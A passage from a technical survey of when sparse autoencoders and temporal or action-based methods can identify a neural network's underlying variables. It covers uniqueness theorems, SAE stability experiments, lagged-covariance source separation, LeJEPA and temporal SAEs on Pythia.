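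The theorem explains what makes codes stable, but its guarantee does not cover any SAE in current use. With 40 active atoms and activations of length one, the proof requires an error below about 0.007 on every input, even if the atoms in each combined support are perpendicular. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on real networks have typical errors of 0.4 to 0.5. The theorem is also about agreement between two SAEs, and Nelson and colleagues stress that it does not show that SAEs recover the true variables.

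### Whether training finds the right code

Even if the right dictionary and codes are unique, an SAE may not recover them. Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation, which an SAE approximates with a fixed one-layer encoder.

The three atoms 120 degrees apart, from Shi and colleagues, show the limits of the shortcut. If features cannot be negative and at most two are active, every activation has exactly one code. The activations $d_1$, $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$ all contain one unit of the first atom, so the first feature should equal 1 each time. Before ReLU, that feature is $w \cdot h + b$ for some vector $w$ and constant $b$. For it to equal 1 in all three cases, $w$ must be perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, which is possible in a plane only if $w$ is zero. The feature would then equal 1 for every activation, including $d_2$ alone, where it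 should be 0, so no choice of $w$ and $b$ gives the right code in all four cases.

O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a one-layer encoder always falls short in this way when there are more variables than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. They measured the gap on artificial data with 16 variables, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. With the true dictionary supplied, an encoder with a hidden layer produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was nearly 10% higher than an SAE's. Sparse coding, which solves for each code separately, did better still. When each method also learned the dictionary, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10%.

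People often defend the simple encoder by arguing that a more powerful one might find variables that the network does not use. O'Neill and Klindt compared the two kinds on GPT-2. With about 40 active features each, the reconstruction error was 6.2% of the variance for the simple encoder and 5.1% for the larger one. GPT-4's explanations of the features were about equally accurate for both. This is evidence against the worry that better encoders make features uninterpretable, but it does not show whether GPT-2 uses the features.

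Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive an exact solution for a simplified SAE with no biases and a decoder that is the transpose of the encoder. They assume that the true directions form opposing pairs or regular polygons. The atoms of one optimal SAE are then exactly the true directions, but its codes are still wrong. For example, if three variables whose directions form an equilateral triangle have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their codes are 0.3, 0 and 0.

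Part of this loss does not depend on the encoder. The three atoms sum to zero, so values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. A better encoder could at least return these values, which rebuild the activation exactly. In another example, two variables with values 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions and leave a net 0.2. A third variable, with a value of 0.5, then has the largest feature although it is the weakest of the three.

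Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only as the share of inputs on which each variable is zero approaches 100%. Variables are then so seldom active together that they rarely interfere with one another. How close to 100% is close enough depends on the number of variables. With 200 independent variables, each zero on 99% of inputs, 69% of the inputs with any active variable have at least two. If each is zero on 99.9% of inputs, this falls to about 10%. In their test with 200 variables in 20 dimensions, features became more specific as the variables became rarer.

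That test goes beyond the theorem, however, which assumes that no two directions have a positive dot product. A 20-dimensional space can hold at most 40 such directions, and when all 40 are present, they form 20 opposing pairs at right angles to one another. As with the mug and the block, rotating the pairs does not make the reconstruction less accurate, so the reconstruction error alone cannot make the solution unique. Any ReLU SAE with at least twice as many features as activation dimensions could use such rotated pairs. The L1 penalty or the limit on active features therefore has to select the right directions.

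Tang and colleagues extend the result to SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, but the same problem remains. They show that, for extremely sparse variables, the error is near its minimum exactly when the SAE can reconstruct each variable's direction individually. Rotated pairs also meet this condition.

Tang and colleagues also show how training can get stuck. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps one active feature, and the first feature responds more strongly than the second to each of two variables. The second feature is then never active, so it receives no training signal, and the first feature's atom settles at a weighted average of the two variables' directions. If the directions are perpendicular, occur equally often and activate the feature equally, this average is the merged atom $(0.5, 0.5)$ from before. A better dictionary exists, but small changes to the weights increase the error.

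### Agreement between trained SAEs

Nelson and colleagues tried to fix these problems one at a time. They first let features be negative and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, which removes the need for opposing atoms. Next they penalized violations of the approximate isometry condition. Finally they replaced the one-layer encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. All the SAEs had 4,096 atoms and 768-dimensional inputs.

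The artificial inputs came from a known random dictionary of the same size. The real ones came from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, an image model. In each cell of the table, the first number is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the overlap between the supports of two training runs, meaning the share of atoms active in either run that are active in both:

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
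|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 / 0.11 | 0.166 / 0.40 | 0.217 / 0.52 |
| With negative features | 0.318 / 0.49 | 0.177 / 0.63 | 0.235 / 0.52 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.318 / 0.49 | 0.179 / 0.53 | 0.237 / 0.59 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.001 / 1.00 | 0.148 / 0.38 | 0.191 / 0.36 |

On the artificial data, the encoder clearly limited how well the supports agreed between runs. With negative features, matched atoms from two runs had an average cosine of 0.94, but the supports overlapped by only half. When Nelson and colleagues applied a classical sparse-coding algorithm to the same atoms, the overlap rose to 0.91. The five-step encoder eliminated the remaining gap.

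On the real networks, the five-step encoder gave the lowest error and the least agreement between runs. For Pythia, an overlap of 0.38 means that two runs share about 22 of their 40 active atoms on an input, compared with about 31 for the most stable version, which had no isometry penalty. No single version improved on the TopK SAE in both reconstruction and stability on real activations, although Nelson and colleagues present their changes as improving both. They suspect that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, but allow that the SAEs may be too small. Real activations may also lack the sparse structure of the artificial data.

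### Variables that are never absent

The position of the mug and the angle of a robot's joint have values in every frame, so they lack the zeros that the uniqueness theorems require. Suppose the activations hold ten independent positions along ten perpendicular directions, and a TopK SAE has ten opposing pairs of atoms. With fewer than ten active features, the SAE cannot reconstruct the activations exactly. With ten it can, but it can do so equally well if the pairs are rotated together, so the limit on active features does not select the true axes.

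Hindupur and colleagues found the first problem in an experiment with five clusters of points, which varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active features exceeded the cluster's dimension. A real scene may also vary in complexity, with two moving objects in one frame and ten in another, but a TopK SAE keeps the same number of features active for both frames.

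A ReLU SAE can vary how many features are active, but each feature is active only on one side of a flat boundary. If the activation stores the mug's position along a single line, a feature can mark the right half of the table or its far right end, but not the middle. In a two-dimensional test by Hindupur and colleagues, ReLU features scored 1 out of 1 at identifying a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but at best 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate. JumpReLU features, which stay at zero until their input passes a threshold, had the same results. An SAE that measures distances to learned reference points scored 1 on both clusters. Its features could mark the middle of the table, but it would divide one continuous position among several of them.

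Angles lead to the same kind of division even in standard SAEs. Hindupur and colleagues point to language models that store the days of the week in a circle, and Klindt and colleagues name an object's pose as a variable that may not fit their linear picture. Suppose a network stores an angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, with every angle equally common. An SAE has $m$ evenly spaced atoms of length one and uses one at a time. If the nearest atom is at an angle $\varphi$ from the point, the best feature value is $\cos\varphi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. The worst case is halfway between two atoms:

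$$\text{worst squared error} = \sin^2(\pi/m)$$

With 8 atoms this is 0.146, and with 16 it is 0.038. Rotating all the atoms by the same angle changes neither the worst error nor the average error. So one training run might produce a feature centred on 0 degrees and another a feature centred on 10 degrees, and neither would be more correct.

Allowing two active atoms does not make the dictionary unique. Any point on the circle is then an exact combination of its two neighbouring atoms, so the error is zero however we rotate the set. The classical theorem does not apply because it requires every set of four atoms to be linearly independent, and in a plane any three are dependent.

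Adding atoms does not make the theorem by Nelson and colleagues apply to the circle either, because it moves the SAE further from meeting the theorem's conditions. If we allow negative features, we can merge opposite atoms, so 8 atoms become 4. The worst error, measured as a length, is still 0.38, while the proof allows at most 0.008. Doubling the number of atoms halves the error to about 0.20, but it also makes neighbouring atoms more alike, and the permitted error falls to 0.0012.

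The atoms identify the circle's plane, and a researcher could read the angle from their combined output. Individual features are less informative. With 8 atoms, each is active over a 45-degree sector and varies only between 0.92 and 1 within it. Its value is the same 10 degrees to either side of the sector's centre, so the code does not distinguish the two directions of turn. As the object rotates steadily, the activation moves smoothly around the circle, but the active feature switches from one atom to the next.

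If some angles are more common than others, the data may fix the orientation of the atoms. For example, if a robot usually stops facing a door or a shelf, training would favour placing atoms in those two directions. Repeated runs might then learn similar atoms, but these would reflect the angles at which the behaviour policy tends to stop rather than any natural division of the angle.

### Variables that always change together

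Movements are sparser than positions, because most objects are still most of the time. Suppose the activations contain the mug's movement along $d_1$ and the block's along $d_2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Both movements are zero in most frames. To recover them, an SAE also needs frames in which each object moves without the other, and whether the data includes such frames depends on the behaviour policy.

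If the policy always pushes both objects by the same amount, the sparsest dictionary has a single merged atom along $d_1 + d_2$, as before. If it always pushes both but by independently varying amounts, the movements cover part of a plane, so one atom is not enough, and many pairs of atoms can reconstruct them. The richness assumption excludes this case, since no input contains one variable without the other.

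Formally, the assumption is satisfied once separate movements have any positive probability, but in practice a few may make little difference. Suppose both objects move by one unit in 99% of the frames with movement, and the mug moves alone in the remaining 1%. The merged atom loses half of the squared length in the frames where the mug moves alone, which is 0.25% of the total across all frames with movement. The SAEs in the table above leave 15% to 24% of the squared length of real activations unexplained, so a researcher would not notice the merger from the reconstruction error.

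A larger dictionary might have three atoms, one for each object and one for the joint movement. It would rebuild every frame exactly with one active feature, which is sparser than the true description, since that needs two active variables whenever both objects move. But the feature for the mug would be inactive in 99% of the frames in which the mug moves. Someone who inspected only the frames where it was active would see the mug moving every time and could easily label the feature "the mug is moving".

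## What the order of events adds

The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries treat the activations as an unordered collection, and so does the training of an ordinary SAE. Suppose a network produces the activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$ while it processes a video of $T$ frames. The SAE's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(h_t; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the SAE's weights, and $\ell$ is the reconstruction error for one activation plus any sparsity penalty. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Shuffling the frames therefore leaves the loss unchanged for every choice of weights, and the best dictionary for the shuffled video is also the best one for the original. The software may shuffle the activations anyway. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, report that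 one library for training SAEs reorders them at random each time it refills its buffer.

Two systems with the same distribution of activations therefore get the same dictionary, however differently they behave over time. Imagine that random pushes disturb the mug and the block, while something pulls each of them back towards the middle of its track:

$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + 0.44\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = 0.3\,q_t + 0.95\,\varepsilon'_t$$

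Here $\varepsilon_t$ and $\varepsilon'_t$ are Gaussian numbers with variance 1, drawn afresh at each time step. The mug's position changes slowly and the block's changes quickly, but over a long video the two positions are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose a hidden linkage connects the two objects on a second table, so that $u = (p+q)/\sqrt 2$ follows the slow rule and $v = (q-p)/\sqrt 2$ follows the fast one. In any single frame, $p$ and $q$ are still independent Gaussians with variance 1, so photographs of the linked table are statistically identical to photographs of the unlinked one. If a network stores the positions in the same way for both tables, its activations also have the same distribution. An SAE then has the same set of best dictionaries in both cases, even though the quantities that change independently are $p$ and $q$ on the unlinked table and $u$ and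 $v$ on the linked one.

The atoms may still be right if the variables are sparse enough for the dictionary to be unique. A warning lamp that is lit in 1% of frames gets the same atom whether it stays on for one stretch or flashes at random. The dictionary contains the correct variable but no information about how the lamp changes from one frame to the next.

### What the network may already have stored

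The SAE has this limitation, but the network it is trained on may not. Suppose the mug keeps sliding after a push. A network trained to predict the next frame needs the mug's velocity, which it can compute from the last two frames and store in its current activation. A recurrent network carries such a summary from frame to frame, and a language model's activation at each token can depend on all earlier tokens. A static dictionary could therefore have an atom for a variable, such as velocity, that no single frame shows. Velocity may even be easier for an SAE to find than position, because movements are sparser than positions.

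However, the atoms still depend only on how the activations are distributed at single moments. Suppose the block is attached to a spring and subject to friction and random Gaussian kicks. In the long run, its position and velocity at any one moment are independent Gaussians. If the network stores both with variance 1 along perpendicular directions, the distribution of activations is the same in every direction in that plane. Although each activation contains the history, this distribution gives an SAE no basis for separating position from velocity.

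### Recovering variables from lagged correlations

The order of the frames can supply the missing axes. Return to the unlinked table, and suppose the network stores the mug's position along $d_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and the block's along $d_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$, which is a 45-degree rotation. The covariance matrix of the activations is the identity, so it gives no hint of the two directions. The covariance between each activation and the next one is more informative:

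$$E[h_t h_{t+1}^\top] = 0.9\,d_1 d_1^\top + 0.3\,d_2 d_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvectors of a matrix are the directions that it scales without turning. Multiplying this matrix by $d_1$ gives $0.9\,d_1$, and multiplying it by $d_2$ gives $0.3\,d_2$. It turns every other direction, so its eigenvectors recover the mug's direction and the block's, up to order and sign. For the linked table, the same calculation gives 0.3 and 0.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the tables no longer look alike.

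The method works only if the two correlations differ. If both were 0.6, the lagged matrix would be 0.6 times the identity. Every direction would then be an eigenvector, so the rotation would remain unknown.

Counting shows why one extra matrix can be enough. In the earlier example with 768 variables, the ordinary covariance matrix supplied only 295,296 numbers for the 589,824 entries of the mixing matrix. A lagged covariance matrix supplies another 295,296, for a total of 590,592. This equals the number of unknowns, which are the entries of the mixing matrix and the 768 lagged correlations.

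Engineers have used this idea for decades in blind source separation, the problem of recovering signals from their mixtures. *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* (Miettinen, Illner and colleagues, 2014) credits the basic method, AMUSE, to Tong and colleagues in 1990. AMUSE rescales the data so that their covariance matrix is the identity, then takes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix at one chosen lag. The signals must be uncorrelated with one another at every lag, but any number of them can be Gaussian.

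Whether AMUSE can separate two signals can depend on the choice of lag. In an example from Miettinen and colleagues, one of three signals depends on its own value three steps earlier and another on its own value two steps earlier. Both have zero correlation at a lag of one step, so AMUSE cannot separate them with that lag. At two steps, their correlations differ (0 and 0.3). The SOBI method, which Belouchrani and colleagues proposed in 1997, uses several lags and looks for the axes that make the covariance matrices at those lags as nearly diagonal as possible. *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) explains that SOBI fails to separate two variables only if their correlations match each other at every lag used.

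The block on the spring violates the assumption that variables are uncorrelated at every lag, because its velocity predicts its position a moment later. Its position also predicts its later velocity, with an equal and opposite correlation, so the two correlations cancel when we average the lagged matrix with its transpose. Friction makes the remaining diagonal entries differ, so the eigenvectors still separate position from velocity.

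Finite data make signals harder to separate than the theory implies. The tutorial *Blind Source Separation* (2016) warns that signals with similar but different spectra can be separated in principle, but that the results are unreliable in practice. For example, with 1,000 frames, the estimated axes would typically be wrong by about 2 degrees if the correlations were 0.9 and 0.3, but by about 20 degrees if they were 0.62 and 0.58. The largest possible error is 45 degrees.

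Ogawa and Matsumoto (2026), in *Identifiability in Blind Source Separation through Stabilizer Shrinkage*, describe non-Gaussian distributions and lagged correlations as two ways of removing the same ambiguity. Rescaling the data leaves every rotation possible. Each further statistic rules out the rotations that would change it, until only changes of order and sign remain. In their simulations, either kind of evidence can make up for a shortage of the other, so Gaussian variables are separable if their lagged correlations differ enough.

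None of this applies directly to superposition, because AMUSE and SOBI can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions, and an SAE usually has several times more atoms than dimensions.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

The order of events also helps when the data are a nonlinear function of the variables, where independence alone leaves infinitely many solutions. Hyvärinen and Morioka, in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016), use variables whose statistics change over time. They cut the recording into segments and train a network to recognise which segment each data point came from. In a special case of their theorem, this undoes the nonlinear part of the mixing, and linear ICA can then undo the linear part. The order of the variables remains unknown, as does a distortion of each one similar to squaring. If the distortion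 were exactly squaring, we could tell how far the mug is from the middle of the table but not on which side.

A later method by the same two researchers, permutation-contrastive learning, uses the order more directly. It trains a network to distinguish pairs of consecutive data points from pairs in which one point comes from a random time, which would be impossible if the recording were shuffled. According to *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, the method can separate variables with identical distributions, but only if their dependence over time is sufficiently non-Gaussian.

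### A theorem for Gaussian worlds

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero take the opposite approach in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, where Gaussian variables make nonlinear recovery possible. They consider worlds that meet three conditions. The variables are independent and change independently, their distribution stays the same over time, and each new value is a function of the old one plus independent noise. For their main theorem, the variables are also Gaussian and all follow the same rule:

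$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}\;\eta$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the states behind two nearby frames, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the frames. An unknown nonlinear function turns each state into an image, and an encoder turns the image into an embedding. Write $h(z)$ for the embedding that results from state $z$. LeJEPA trains the encoder to minimise

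$$E\,\lVert h(z') - h(z) \rVert^2$$

while keeping the embeddings Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. Without that constraint, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same embedding. With it, bringing the two embeddings closer is equivalent to increasing the correlation between them.

The proof breaks each coordinate of the embedding into Hermite polynomials, which for one variable begin

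$$z, \qquad z^2 - 1, \qquad z^3 - 3z$$

For Gaussian variables, these polynomials are uncorrelated, and any reasonable function is a weighted sum of them. The polynomial of degree $d$ has a correlation of $\rho^d$ between one frame and the next. With $\rho = 0.9$, the three above have correlations of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. If a coordinate gets 90% of its variance from the linear term and 10% from the cubic one, its correlation is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.73$, or about 0.88. Any nonlinear term lowers the correlation, so the best encoder is linear in the true variables. Because its coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, its output is a rotated or reflected copy of the true variables.

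Warpings like those in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which no method could detect from single images, are therefore penalised here. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero tested one that rotates each point by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre, twisting the plane into a spiral. The twisted data have the same Gaussian distribution as the originals, so only the pairs of nearby frames contain evidence of the twist. The trained encoder removed the twist and recovered the original points up to a rotation. In larger simulations, a linear readout of the embedding explained more than 99.9% of the variance of up to 4,096 variables, although the largest case needed bigger training batches.

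The rotation remains for the same reason that AMUSE fails when the correlations are equal. All the variables share one $\rho$, so the lagged covariance of the embedding is $\rho$ times the identity.

Very different rates of change are not a simple fix, because they can make the encoder drop a variable. On the unlinked table, the mug's position has a correlation of 0.9, its square has 0.81, and the block's position has only 0.3. If the constraint only requires uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, the best two-dimensional embedding consists of the mug's position and its square, and the block is missing. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero observed this kind of substitution in trained encoders. An older method by Sprekeler and colleagues avoids it by extracting one variable at a time, slowest first, and removing every function of that variable before looking for the next. It recovers individual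 variables, but errors accumulate, and it has worked for six variables at most.

### Why the variables must be Gaussian

A second theorem shows that this guarantee requires the Gaussian assumption. The theorem applies to any world that meets the three general conditions, with the embedding constrained only to have uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. If every optimal encoder under this constraint is linear in the true variables, then those variables are Gaussian.

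This is because an optimal encoder favours the function of each variable that changes most slowly over time. For noise of constant strength, that function is a straight line only if the slope of the log density is also a straight line, which is true only of a Gaussian. For other distributions, the slowest function still always rises or always falls, but it is curved. A similar example, just outside the theorem's conditions, is a mug that jitters between walls at $-1$ and $1$ and is equally likely to be anywhere between them. The slowest function of its position $p$ is $\sin(\pi p/2)$, which compresses the positions near the walls.

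Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero also bound the error when training leaves the loss slightly above its minimum, but the bound weakens as neighbouring frames become more alike. With a perfectly scaled embedding and an excess loss of 0.001, the bound allows a squared error of about 0.01 at $\rho = 0.95$ and about 0.75 at $\rho = 0.999$, a level of similarity that consecutive frames of a smooth video often reach.

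### The same arm under two sampling schemes

Their most instructive experiment uses Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints. The shoulder and wrist angles completely determine the arm's pose, and the encoder receives 64-by-64-pixel images. In one version, the researchers drew both angles of the first pose in each pair from Gaussian distributions and generated the second pose with the rule above. In the other, the pairs came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards goals. Both versions used 100,000 image pairs and the same rendering.

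With Gaussian sampling, a linear readout of the embedding explained 67% of the variance of the angles at $\rho = 0.3$, and 95% once $\rho$ reached 0.9. The policy's data gave much less consistent results. The table shows the share of variance explained, where a negative value means that the readout did worse than always guessing the average:

| Frames between the two images | Shoulder, from the embedding | Wrist, from the embedding | Embedding, from both angles |
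|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

The last column matters because an embedding can contain the angles and still be far from a rotated copy of them. Even at the best spacing, the angles linearly explain only half of the embedding's variance, compared with 95% under good Gaussian sampling.

The physics of the arm was identical in both versions, so the difference came from how the data was sampled. However, the experiment does not isolate the Gaussian assumption, because under the policy the wrist favoured two positions, the joints changed at different rates, and the shoulder sometimes turned past a half-circle, where its angle wraps around. Every encoder was also scored on images with Gaussian angles, which favours Gaussian sampling. An encoder trained on the policy's data was therefore tested on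 poses that were rare in its training, which may explain some of the loss.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero recommend collecting data with something closer to a random walk. Their theorem does not cover how known actions affect the transition, which they leave as an open problem.

Recovering the state up to rotation is enough for some purposes. Planning in a rotated copy of the state provably gives the same actions at the same cost, provided the cost depends only on quantities that rotation preserves, such as distances. A planner that moves the arm towards a goal therefore does not need a separate coordinate for the wrist.

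### Consequences for the two-step argument

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues' argument for SAEs first requires a linear embedding of the variables, then relies on sparse coding to recover them. Sparse coding fails when the variables are Gaussian. LeJEPA cannot avoid this problem because, by the Gaussian uniqueness theorem, only Gaussian variables guarantee a linear embedding in the worlds the theorem covers.

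In real training, linear recovery works for a wider range of distributions than the theorem about the first step covers. When Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero varied the shape of the variables' distribution, linear recovery was best for Gaussian variables but stayed high for a range of heavy-tailed ones, which are closer to what sparse coding needs. But LeJEPA pushes the embedding towards a Gaussian whatever the variables are. To the extent that it succeeds, it removes the non-Gaussian structure that an SAE would use.

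There are at least two possible ways around the conflict. One is to use the order of events again in the second step. Suppose the two variables have correlations of 0.9 and 0.85. The square of the slower variable has a correlation of 0.81, below 0.85, so the best embedding contains both variables in linear form. Because their correlations differ, AMUSE could then find each variable's direction, which an SAE fitted to single embeddings could not do.

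The other option is to require only that the embedding's coordinates be uncorrelated with variance 1, not that the embedding be Gaussian. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero suggest that if all the variables have the same non-Gaussian distribution and the same transition, the embedding should be a rotation of the variables after each has been smoothly, nonlinearly rescaled. Linear ICA could then undo the rotation and recover each variable up to that rescaling. They leave a rigorous proof to future work.

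The conflict is specific to this way of obtaining a linear representation. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem about classifiers, for example, does not require Gaussian variables.

### Adding relations over time to an SAE

Song and colleagues change the SAE itself so that its loss depends on order. They apply it to language models, where each time step is a token and neighbouring activations are far from independent. Their model assumes that the activation is a linear mixture of variables, $h_t = A z_t$, and that the variables influence one another:

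$$z_t = \sum_{\tau} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ hold the effects of variables from $\tau$ tokens earlier. The matrix $M$ holds the effects between variables at the same token, and these effects must not form loops. In a legal document, for instance, a variable for "appeals" might raise a variable for "affirmed" several tokens later.

The guarantee comes from an earlier theorem by Li and colleagues for nonlinear mixing. It recovers each variable up to a rescaling curve, and since both the true mixing and the fitted one are linear here, the curve must be a straight line. This gives recovery up to order and scale under three main assumptions:

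- **Smooth density.** The joint density of the variables over three successive steps, given the step before, is positive everywhere and has three derivatives.
- **Sufficient variability.** Changing the past variables changes certain second and third derivatives of the log density in enough different ways.
- **Sparse relations.** No variable has a neighbour that is also linked to all of its other neighbours, where two variables are neighbours if they depend on each other directly.

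The fitted model must also match the distribution of the data exactly and use the fewest possible links. Recovering the causal graph as well requires that variables linked within a step have different causes in the past.

The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \hat\varepsilon_t \rVert_1 + \beta\Big(\sum_\tau \lVert \hat B_\tau \rVert_1 + \lVert \hat M \rVert_1\Big)$$

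Here $\hat\varepsilon_t$ is what remains of the features after subtracting what the fitted relations predict. Because $\hat\varepsilon_t$ depends on earlier tokens, shuffling the activations changes the loss, so Song and colleagues had to turn off shuffling in their software. Their model penalizes only the unpredictable part of each feature, whereas an ordinary SAE penalizes every active feature. A variable like the mug's position, which always has a value but changes slowly, would therefore add little to the penalty. Earlier methods modelled $\varepsilon$ as Gaussian. Song and colleagues chose a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, to avoid the rotation ambiguity of Gaussian noise.

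### Tests on artificial data and on Pythia

In a test with three variables, the model closely recovered the variables and both sets of relations. In tests with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, its mean correlation coefficient, the average correlation between each learned feature and the true variable matched to it, was about 0.9. One rival method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another could not handle more than 16.

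A score of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with same-step relations can be rewritten without them. If we define new variables $\tilde z_t = (I - M)z_t$ and adjust the other matrices to match, the activations stay the same and the new variables have no same-step relations. Only the preference for fewer links can rule this version out. In the larger tests, each variable received half the value of the variable before it in the list, so the new variables would be $z_i - 0.5\,z_{i-1}$. Ignoring the influence of earlier steps, these have a correlation of about 0.87 with the true variables. A method that failed to identify the same-step relations could therefore still score nearly 0.9.

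On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens and mostly used 3,072 features and lags of up to 20 tokens. They tested whether the model could find obvious patterns in three kinds of text, such as "appeals" followed by "affirmed" in court documents. The score is the coefficient for the expected relation divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For comparison, they fitted a regression over time to the features of a standard SAE:

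| Text | Standard SAE with regression | Song and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal documents | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML files | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Emails | 0.74 | 2.66 |

These differences are large, but a model with a penalty on its relations has an advantage on this score. The penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero, which lowers the standard deviation and raises the score even if the expected relation is no stronger. The regression, as described, had no such penalty, so adding one would make the comparison fairer.

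The model also scored about as well as ordinary SAEs on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. For example, its reconstruction loss was 0.0108, compared with 0.0110 for a ReLU SAE and 0.0097 for a TopK SAE. But the appendix gives the same scores for a simplified version fitted to another language model, Gemma-2-2B, with same-step relations only. The scores therefore don't appear to measure the effect of adding relations over time.

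### Whether the guarantee applies

The theorem requires an invertible mixture. If the mixing is linear, there can be no more variables than activation dimensions, and Pythia-160M has 768. Song and colleagues trained a version with 768 features but focused on versions with 3,072 and 6,144 because training was more stable at those sizes. They argue that a larger dictionary is still invertible if the variables are sparse, and cite Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem.

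This satisfies one assumption but violates the smoothness assumption, which requires a positive density everywhere and so rules out sparse variables. The model's equation also conflicts with sparsity, because the continuous noise it adds at every step would almost never leave a variable at zero. The implementation produces the zeros by keeping only the largest features, a step that is not part of the model in the theorem.

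The Laplace noise does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. Its density has a corner at zero, so it lacks the required derivatives there. Elsewhere its logarithm is linear, so the second and third derivatives are zero and cannot vary as the second assumption requires. The three-variable test shows that recovery is possible in at least one such case, but the theorem does not explain why. Because the noise is non-Gaussian, linear ICA may better explain part of the success.

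Even if a relation is recovered correctly, the language model may not use it. Courts write "affirmed" after "appeals" regardless of how Pythia works, so features that only track the two words would show the same relation over time. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their clearest examples follow the explicit syntax of legal text and code. Testing whether one variable drives another inside the network would require changing the earlier feature and checking whether the later one changes too.

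## What known actions add

Suppose the mug's position and the block's position each have a correlation of 0.6 from one frame to the next, so the order of the frames cannot separate them. If someone sometimes pushes only the mug and a log records each push, we can use the log to find the mug's direction in the activations, which the images alone don't determine, because each push shifts the activations along that direction. The log also helps us work out where the mug would have gone after a different push, which passive recordings often leave unanswered.

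### Defining variables by what actions change

In 2018 Higgins and colleagues proposed a definition of disentanglement based on transformations of the world, such as sliding the mug or sliding the block. The transformations of one kind form a group, meaning that they can be combined and undone. Write $g \cdot w$ for the state that results when transformation $g$ acts on state $w$, and $f(w)$ for the representation of $w$. The definition first requires every transformation to have a matching effect on the representation:

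$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$$

It also requires the representation to split into parts, with each group of transformations changing only its own part. The coordinates $p$ and $q$ satisfy this for the table, but the rotated coordinates $u = (p+q)/\sqrt 2$ and $v = (q-p)/\sqrt 2$ do not, because sliding the mug changes both. Which coordinates satisfy the definition depends on the transformations we start from. If we could only push both objects the same way or push them apart, $u$ and $v$ would satisfy it and $p$ and $q$ would not.

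Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, prove that a symmetry-based disentangled representation cannot be learned from still images alone. In their example, an object changes colour in a fixed cycle, which could run from red to green to blue or from red to blue to green. Both worlds produce the same still images, but a representation that correctly predicts the next colour in one is wrong in the other. Only transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the image that follows, can distinguish them.

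The theorem concerns what actions do, so it leaves open whether still images can reveal the coordinates themselves. In one of the experiments, a variational autoencoder trained on still images recovered a disc's horizontal and vertical positions up to scale. The disc moved left, right, up and down on a plane whose opposite edges were joined, so that it reappeared on the left after leaving on the right. By Locatello and colleagues' theorem, the recovery must have depended on favourable assumptions in the method or the data. A second network then had to learn the effect of each move from transitions.

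Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also wanted each move to act on the representation as a matrix. Two coordinates are not enough, because no matrix can make a straight line wrap around. Four are enough if the horizontal and vertical positions are each represented as a point on a separate circle, so that a step to the right rotates the first circle and leaves the second unchanged. The method for still images used only two of the four coordinates it was given. Forward-VAE, a model trained on transitions, learned the two circles. But its designers had fixed in advance which two coordinates the horizontal moves could change, so the model did not have to discover which actions belonged together.

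### When each action affects few variables

A method that discovers a grouping by itself needs a reason to prefer it over others. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues propose choosing the variables that need the fewest causal links. In their example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball while someone steers the robot by remote control. The steering directly affects only the robot, which may later bump into the ball. From the images and steering commands, the method has to learn the three positions and the links between them.

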